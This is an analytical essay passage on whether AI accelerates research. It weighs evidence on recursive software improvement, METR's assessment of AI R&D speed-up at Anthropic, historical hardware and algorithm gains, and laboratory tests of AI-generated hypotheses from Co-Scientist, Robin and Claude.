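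If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for computing, and progress explodes when φ + λ > 1. For φ below 1, this is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ). If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps F however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because even a fixed human staff could then cause an explosion.

They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1% fall in this relative price goes with a rise of more than 1% in computing power per employee, σ is above 1. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

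The calculation has two versions. The first uses the amount of computing power. The second uses the number of experiments near the size of its largest models that a company can afford, on the theory that researchers learn too little about large models from tests on small ones. Each of these experiments costs more as the largest models grow.

| Data and method | σ with plain computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
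|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is negative, which the model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. So the first method allows for an explosion in software alone, while the second rules it out.

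Whitfill and Wu say all their checks give similar results, but one puts the elasticity (σ) in the first column at 0.89, below 1 instead of above it. An elasticity slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up. In the weak-link formula with equal weights on computing and labour, a hundred times more labour raises research output about 35x when σ is 2.58 and about 7x when it is 0.89. At 0.89, output can rise at most about 300x, however much labour is added.

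The data are a bigger worry, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second method is about that number. They acknowledge that their estimate "could be badly wrong". The evidence in both columns is too weak to settle the matter.

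Replies to Whitfill and Wu's objection have so far mostly narrowed the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that, on the limited data available, a loop in software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but finds it unclear whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the next model, and treats a shortage of any of the three as something that could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves the shortage of experiments to later work, so its model can't answer the objection.

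Much depends on how well AI can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but assume that AI is no better than people at such predictions. If it became steadily better, the same chips would yield a growing number of useful experiments. AI could also choose its experiments more carefully, which is the same gain as a higher hit rate in the electrolyte search. The software loop may therefore depend on AI getting good at applying the Hypothesis route to AI itself.

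A shortage of computing power would hurt the software loop but make better chips more valuable, since both the AI researchers and their experiments run on them. A reader convinced by the second column should expect the Hardware route to matter more to AI progress, and factories to limit the pace of that progress.

### AI's own software and the software of other sciences

The software loop improves the programs that train and run AI, while the Software route covers research software in every field. Whitfill and Wu mention a small example of the loop, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time for training a language model by 1%. That saves Google money but does not speed up a chemist's molecular dynamics program.

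The two do overlap in learned simulators. A better way of training neural networks might improve a weather model or a model of molecules as well as a chatbot, but the gains would be limited where good laboratory data are scarce, as in biology. Many of the gains in Forethought's software loop, such as synthetic data for language models, may not apply to simulators at all.

Better AI software mostly helps other fields indirectly, by producing a better AI that somebody then has to apply to battery chemistry or climate models. An AI company competing with others may prefer to use its best models and most of its chips for AI research. AI could therefore improve very fast for a few years while the simulation software of other fields improved much less.

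Better chips help other sciences more directly, because a laboratory can run its existing programs on them. But AI chips do most of their work in low-precision arithmetic, and many physics simulations need high precision, so a chip that is ten times faster for AI may speed up a DFT calculation much less.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

The best evidence on the software loop comes from Anthropic, where the nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR examined internal benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier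 rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

The cause of the rise is much less certain than the rise itself. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. But METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other developers, and most of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real research. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October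 2026* (2026).

A doubling of the pace fits the models, but it does not show that r is above 1, because progress speeds up when AI first takes over research tasks even if the feedback loop later fades. Evidence that r is above 1 would be a pace that kept rising after AI was doing nearly all the work. One fast year also does not settle the dispute over computing power, because testing the software-only loop would require a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which is some evidence against an early halt.

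In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might soon meet this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. However, the central estimate is 1.9x and the range is wide, so the data can't show whether a company is just below the threshold or just above it.

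The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, took METR's estimate as its main new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the estimate implies a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. This is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

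All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

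Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extrapolating the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7x estimate. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. Agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because several draw on the same company's recent record. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3x, which METR would not find surprising, much of the reason for the change no longer holds.

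By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu was judging what contributed to recent gains, while the October report compared the overall pace with the past, so both can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the extra. The audiences also differed,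 and a company has reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and play it up in an interview about new products.

A faster pace can also come from a single invention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's period of comparison, so their arrival alone can't easily explain the later jump at Anthropic. But another such invention could produce a similar jump without any feedback loop, and no one could tell from benchmark scores alone whether an invention or a feedback loop had caused it.

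## How much past progress came from faster computers and how much from better software

Forecasters, oil companies and chess programmers have tracked their computers and their results for decades. Their records show roughly how much results improved with faster machines and with better programs before AI could help design either. As with the benchmark scores at Anthropic, the effects are hard to separate because several causes acted at once.

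### Five fields that kept records

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered figures on computing power and performance in five fields: chess programs, Go programs, temperature forecasts from the American weather agency NOAA, entries in a contest for predicting protein structure, and BP's offshore exploration wells. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation the line accounts for, both in performance itself and in its changes from one data point to the next.

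| Field and measure | Data points | Gain with ten times more computing | Variation in performance | Variation in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% | 3% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, error three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Weather, error seven days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F | 73% | 3% |
| Protein structure, score out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 95% |
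| Oil, BP's drilling success rate | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

Weather forecasts improved steadily only because computing power grew exponentially. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew about tenfold every five and a half years. If that pattern held, AI-designed chips that were ten times faster would reduce the error by about a third of a degree, roughly as much as it fell every five and a half years over that period.

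The 88% for chess measures how closely progress tracked computing power, not how much of the progress faster computers caused. Suppose that computing power doubled every year and did nothing for chess, while programmers found a trick worth 50 rating points every year. The figure would then be 100%, even though faster computers had contributed nothing. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe their result as the effect of computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

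The last column shows a standard check for this problem, which tests whether performance jumped when computing power jumped. On this test, the link is much weaker in every field except protein structure, where it rests on only four changes. For forecasts four or more days ahead, the link is too weak to distinguish from chance. But the check is too strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

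Thompson and colleagues base their claim that more computing power causes better results on experiments within the fields they study. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, for example, it can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two hours and see whether the result improves. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but not how much of the 2.8-degree improvement since 1972 came from it.

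The oil figures are the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's numbers looked wrong. They estimate that BP's success rate rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing and falls by 14 points a year as the easy sites run out. BP's computers became about 200,000 times more powerful between 1999 and 2020, so the estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by 228 points and the loss of easy sites lowered it by 294, even though the rate can only range from 0 to 100%.

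A better method is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. Thompson and colleagues cite such a test in chess. A modern program on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later, using 480 specialised processors. Old programs also play much better on modern machines, so faster computers and better software both contributed a lot.

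Even this test can't separate the two completely, because faster computers help people find better algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that programmers may always have plenty of good ideas but lack the computing power to try them. If so, some past progress in software should count towards the Hardware route.

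### How fast algorithms improved

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) compared improvements in 113 families of algorithms with improvements in hardware. A family is all the known methods for one problem. The paper used formulas for how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the problem, instead of timing programs. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

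Finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum is one of the problems whose algorithms have improved most. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings* compares this improvement with hardware progress for a list of a million numbers. The obvious method adds up every possible stretch separately, so its steps grow with the cube of the list's length, to about 10¹⁸. The best method goes through the list once, in about a million steps. That is a trillion times fewer steps, and no chip has ever been a trillion times faster than its predecessor. But the better method doesn't help a scientist whose program spends its time on problems whose algorithms have stagnated.

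There may also be less room left to improve algorithms. According to Thompson's talk *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), nearly two thirds of the problems already have theoretically optimal algorithms, meaning that no other algorithm can make the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. AI can still speed up programs for these problems by exploiting special cases, accepting approximate answers or using the chip more efficiently.

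AI has meanwhile made progress on problems where the optimum was unknown. The results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) include faster methods for multiplying matrices and for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. Scientific programs use both operations constantly, but they may not run any faster with the new methods, as the history of linear programming shows.

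### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple weighted sums. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each crude oil to buy. Robert Bixby, who helped write the commercial solver CPLEX, timed successive versions of linear programming software on the same machine and measured the gain from faster machines separately. By his figures, better algorithms made solvers about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and better machines made them another 1,600 times faster. Together, these gains cut a two-month calculation to about a second.

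On a logarithmic scale, algorithms accounted for 52% of the gain. This is much better evidence than a correlation, although Bixby sold solvers and his figure for algorithms compares a single method from 1988 with the fastest of three in 2004. A more famous estimate is a 43,000-fold gain from algorithms and only 1,000-fold from machines, but it comes from a single production-planning problem, so it is a poor guide to the average.

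The oldest method, the simplex method, treats the possible plans as a many-sided shape and moves from corner to corner towards the best one. Mathematicians proved in 1972 that its running time could grow exponentially with the number of constraints, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). People kept using it because it was fast in practice.

The ellipsoid method, which came later, has a much better guarantee. Its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. But the number of arithmetic operations still depends on how many digits it takes to write the numbers down, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. A strongly polynomial algorithm would remove that dependence, and researchers had looked for one for decades. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture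 Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released one that its AI had found.

The new algorithm probably won't noticeably speed up the refinery's calculations. A theoretical bound covers the worst possible problem, and real ones are rarely that bad. Ordinary solvers also store each number with a fixed number of digits, so the dependence that the new algorithm removes seldom slows them much. According to NVIDIA's technical blog, interior-point methods, a family of fast modern solvers, usually take 20 to 200 rounds whatever the size of the problem.

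An algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee can be far slower. In an invented example with n = 10,000 variables, an existing solver needs 50 rounds of n³ operations, or 5 × 10¹³ in all. A strongly polynomial algorithm that needed n⁵ operations would take 10²⁰, or two million times as many. The ellipsoid method had much the same problem, as practitioners found it slower than simplex.

OpenAI's AI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day, according to which a fairly short path along the shape's edges always connects any two of its corners. Since the conjecture is false, the textbook version of the simplex method can't be fast on every problem. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest shape in the disproof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and real solvers don't use the textbook version. They shift the constraints slightly, for example, and Huiberts and colleagues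 had already proved that this makes the method run in polynomial time.

AI may help practitioners more by writing a new program for each hard problem. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (2026), Rybin describes giving the model open problems from public collections, including ten that commercial solvers had failed to settle in nine years. The model designed a specialized algorithm for each problem and beat existing software, taking 30 minutes on average.

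### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists have tried to compute that shape with faster hardware, hand-built software and learned models. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory, took the hardware approach with its Anton computers, whose chips it designed almost solely for molecular dynamics. In 2010 it simulated a millisecond of a small protein's motion, roughly a hundred times longer than any earlier simulation. That takes about 400 billion steps of 2.5 millionths of a nanosecond each. A year later its researchers simulated twelve small proteins folding into their correct shapes, using physics alone.

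In 2012, Raval and colleagues at the laboratory used Anton to simulate 24 proteins for at least 100 microseconds each. They started from rough models and hoped these would settle into the true structures, but most drifted further away. The main cause seemed to be errors in the rules for the forces between atoms, which a faster machine would not have fixed.

Rosetta, the best-known hand-built program, leaves out most of the physics. It assembles a structure from short pieces of known proteins and rates the result with an energy formula. Its developers tested how much more computing helped the same program, and Thompson and colleagues analysed the results. Their regression table gives a gain of only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 for ten times more computing. (Their text gives 3 to 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The comparison across different programs had given 6.7 points.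 Most of those 6.7 points therefore probably came from better software that happened to be run on bigger computers, although nobody can be sure with only five data points from some 200 papers.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's learned model, changed the field in 2020, when it reached a median score of 92 in the prediction contest and 87 on the proteins with no known relatives to copy from. DeepMind trained it in about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own machine-learning chips, a modest amount of computing for a large AI company. The advance came mainly from better software, but it also needed fast chips and a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over half a century.

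AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but, unlike Anton's simulations, does not show how the protein gets there or how it moves when a drug binds to it. Biologists still use molecular dynamics to study both, and faster hardware still helps them.

### Weather forecasting

Traditional weather programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations of air flow, heat and moisture in each. Smaller boxes give better forecasts, but halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The European weather centre, ECMWF, shrank its boxes from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By the same rule, that alone would take almost 13,000 times as much computing. Forecasters also run the program dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the forecast is.

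Better software contributed a lot to progress even in this period. Programmers found more efficient ways to solve the equations, and meteorologists learned to combine satellite readings with the model's estimate of the current weather. Computing power and these methods improved together, so the 94% in the table can't show how much each contributed.

With learned simulators, greater accuracy no longer depends on more computing power. GraphCast, which runs on a single chip, beat ECMWF's main model on about 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023. ECMWF began running its own learned model routinely in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces multiple forecasts. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast that uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its traditional one. At their historical rate of improvement, NOAA's computers would take about 14 years to match that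 gain.

At the start of 2026, ECMWF and NOAA were still running their traditional weather models alongside the learned ones. They have good reasons to keep the traditional models, since the learned ones take their starting conditions from a system built around a traditional model. The learned models were also trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which uses the output of a physics-based program to fill the gaps between old measurements.

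Learned models are weaker where the past is a poor guide. When NOAA introduced its new model, it was worse than the old one at predicting the strength of hurricanes. In a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's traditional model also did better than several learned ones on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A warming climate will produce more record-breaking weather.

### The price of a given level of AI

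Software seems to have mattered even more in AI, though AI's record is short. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of a 75% score dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

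They estimate that this is six times as fast as computing gets cheaper. That implies computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, which explains a sixth of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Something else must account for the remaining factor of 8.5 a year.

Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold to algorithms after allowing for hardware and competition. Companies can also use more computing in training so that a smaller, cheaper model does the same job, which hides some of the contribution of hardware. They may also sell below cost, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's post points out. Because prices fall fastest at the start, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance and then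 lose it to competitors.

The answer can depend heavily on how progress is measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices. By this index, AI got only about 2.1 times cheaper a year, partly because Zhu tracks prices across the market and not just the cheapest model for each score. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, hardware would explain more than half of that fall. The price of a completed task did not fall, because newer models write out much longer chains of reasoning. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data changes the estimated annual fall by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its size.

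A chip's arithmetic speed also understates what it can do for AI, which depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure how much capacity companies installed, not what they paid for it, so they can't be used to correct the sixth directly, but they suggest that it is too low.

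### What the record leaves out

None of these studies measures how much hypotheses contributed. Each begins after people have agreed on a question and a way to score the answer, and counts any new idea as software. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers tried judging a position by playing many random games from it to the end. AlphaFold relies on an older conjecture that amino acids which touch each other tend to mutate together during evolution. Both ideas were guesses before anyone wrote the programs, so part of the historical gain from software belongs to the Hypothesis route.

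The choice of fields also affects how large computing's role appears. Performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting can be scored clearly and quickly without a laboratory, which makes these fields easy to study and easy to speed up with computers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by the end of the decade. A history of battery chemistry or drug trials would probably show a much smaller role for computing.

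Oil exploration provides the closest measure of how often hypotheses are right, because every well tests a guess about what lies underground. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70% with three-dimensional seismic surveys, which need heavy computing, and 30–35% without them. At those rates, a company with the surveys would drill about 1.4 wells for each success instead of about three, and an onshore well costs $4.9 million to $8.3 million. Some of the difference may arise because companies pay for surveys mainly where the prospects already look good. Even so, the difference suggests that simulation raised the success rate and that faster computers helped by making simulation affordable.

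## Tests of AI-generated hypotheses

Few fields outside oil exploration record their hit rate, but since 2025 several groups have run laboratory tests of AI systems' answers to scientific questions. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published two of the fullest accounts, one of Google's Co-Scientist and the other of Robin, a system from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, and Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The results probably understate what AI can do now, because all of these models are more than a year and a half old.

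### How Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist consists of several agents, each of which is a Gemini model with its own instructions. A scientist describes a goal in plain language and adds any constraints, such as which drugs to consider. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a cycle with four main steps:

- Generation. One agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts, and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they turned out to be true.
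- Criticism. A reviewing agent throws out ideas that are plainly flawed or already known, then checks the rest against the literature. In its most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each one separately. A mistake in a minor assumption can be repaired later.
- Ranking. Another agent compares hypotheses two at a time and picks a winner. Top-ranked ideas get a simulated debate of several rounds, and the others get a single quick comparison.
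- Evolution. A further agent takes the leading ideas and fills gaps in them, simplifies them or combines several into a new one. New ideas then enter the ranking.

Between rounds, another agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to all the other agents' instructions. The underlying model does not change. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026).

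The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with every match. In the standard formula,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

so an idea with a lead of 200 points should win about 76% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced late in a run had higher ratings than its early ones. On 15 hard goals set by biomedical experts, its ideas eventually received higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses. But Co-Scientist's own ranking method produced these ratings, so they measure which ideas a language model prefers, not which are true.

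The experts' rankings were much closer. For 11 of the goals, they ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if all four did equally well. Gottweis and colleagues say the sample is too small for reliable conclusions.

### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

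Laboratory tests are better evidence than either kind of rating. The table covers the tests of possible treatments.

| Test | Who chose the candidates | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, approved drugs | Oncologists, from Co-Scientist's top 30 | 5 | 3 slowed the cancer cells |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier evidence | Experts, from Co-Scientist's ranked list | 3 | 1 slowed several types of cancer cell |
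| Leukaemia, drug combinations | Co-Scientist proposed them | 7 | Mostly helped each other in one cell line, mixed in another |
| Liver fibrosis, targets for drugs | Experts, from Co-Scientist's top ideas | 3 | Drugs for 2 of them reduced scarring |

The best of the first five drugs tested against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, was binimetinib, an approved treatment for skin cancer. It worked at very low doses in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. Doctors had already tried it, with limited success, in a phase II trial on leukaemia patients whose earlier treatment had failed. Co-Scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead, but a test on cells in a dish can't show whether that would work.

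For the next test, the team asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. The one success was KIRA6, a research compound that blocks a protein involved in the cell's response to stress. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of cells without leukaemia took 180. That 18-fold gap holds for only one of the four leukaemia lines. Another took 144 nanomolar, and the remaining two took 870 and 1,750, well above the concentration that harmed the healthy cells.

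Three successes out of five are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The tests also lacked the most important comparison for the Hypothesis route, a second group of drugs either picked by oncologists without Co-Scientist or taken from the bottom of its ranking. Only such a group would show whether Co-Scientist raised the hit rate, since cells without leukaemia just show whether a drug is selective. Oncologists also picked the five drugs out of 30, so they deserve some of the credit for the three successes.

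To treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist proposed targeting proteins that help switch genes on and off, and then suggested drugs that act on them. The researchers tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the drugs worked. One of them, vorinostat, is already approved for a cancer, which would make a trial easier to start. However, the biotechnology researcher Steven O'Reilly told New Scientist in 2025 that researchers already knew these drugs act against fibrosis.

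### Whether the gene-transfer answer was already in print

The bacterial test is easier to score because its answer was already known. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs end up in very different species. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the protein shell that holds its DNA, but needs a tail to enter another bacterium. The team's experiments had shown that cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Since the tail determines which species a phage can enter, a cf-PICI that can use different tails can spread to many species.

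*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a research team asked Co-Scientist a question the team had already answered in unpublished experiments. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis gave the same explanation the team had found. This comparison covers only a single hypothesis.

Much of Co-Scientist's answer had already been published. In 2023, Penadés's group published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. New Scientist reported that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper, and that Penadés accepted that all the pieces were already public, though scattered. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails come from phages of several species. Specialists had not published that inference, but it is a much shorter step than the phrase "two days instead of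 years" suggests, and the researchers helped by asking a question that they knew had an answer. They had spent most of those years on experiments, which Co-Scientist did not do.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin covers more of the research process than Co-Scientist, because it also analyses the results and uses them to choose the next test. Given only the name of a disease, it uses an agent called Crow to search the literature and lists ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranks these by comparing them in pairs. Robin then proposes 30 drugs for the top-ranked test. Another agent, Falcon, writes a report on each drug, and a second round of paired comparisons ranks them. People run the experiments and upload the data. A third agent, Finch, analyses the data, often ten times to see whether the answers agree.

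Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, tested hypotheses from an AI system, also called Robin, for treating dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin read about 550 papers in two batches and suggested helping the cells behind the retina swallow more debris. The team tested five of its top-ranked drugs, although FutureHouse's own account, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, gives the number as ten. One drug, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more. Robin then proposed a second set of drugs. The team tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

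Finch calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold compared with cells that had received only the solvent, but a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75-fold. The version in *Nature* gives 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Finch correctly found an increase but overstated it by a factor of about four. In a loop that ran without people, an error like that could lead to the wrong drug being tested in the next round.

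Robin's idea also had close predecessors. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the choice of Y-27632 to a single paper, which had already shown that it makes sluggish retinal cells swallow more. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme, so it was a natural next candidate. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* (2020) reports a test of the drug on the same type of cell and mentions macular degeneration. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (2020), by Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, describes a screen of compounds for the same effect that Robin was looking for. FutureHouse's claim to be the first to propose ripasudil for the dry form of the disease may still be correct, but it is narrow. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers agreed that the proposal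 was no "move 37", the famous unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine likewise wrote that both systems' successful hypotheses mostly recombine known facts. A machine that only recombined facts could still bring useful treatments forward by years. Ghareeb and colleagues list drugs whose new use became clear 5 to 22 years after the key facts were published.

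FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the thinking time in one cycle of discovery from around 900 hours, more than five months of one person's work at 40 hours a week, to under two hours. But nobody timed a human team on the same task, and the saving applies only to the thinking. In the experiment, the cells swallowed plastic beads, which the team already had, instead of the retinal debris that Robin had suggested. Trials that follow patients for years would be needed to show whether ripasudil slows blindness.

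### What the 950 agents found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a molecular biology result from a laboratory it had opened that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's Claude models, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The agents looked for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use as tools. They searched a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and examined the DNA around the enzymes' genes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found 3,500 candidate systems, which they narrowed to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the 20 came from very large phages. Its enzyme gene was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement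 resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why such repeats are hard to find with ordinary software. A search program sorts sequences by features that people chose in advance, so it misses unusual features they didn't include. Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. In follow-up work, the Anthropic team showed that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats as separate pieces. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

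Biologists disputed the announcement on several grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) gives the most detail. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. The team had also used Claude for coding and drafting, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that this material had ended up in the training data. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication on ART.

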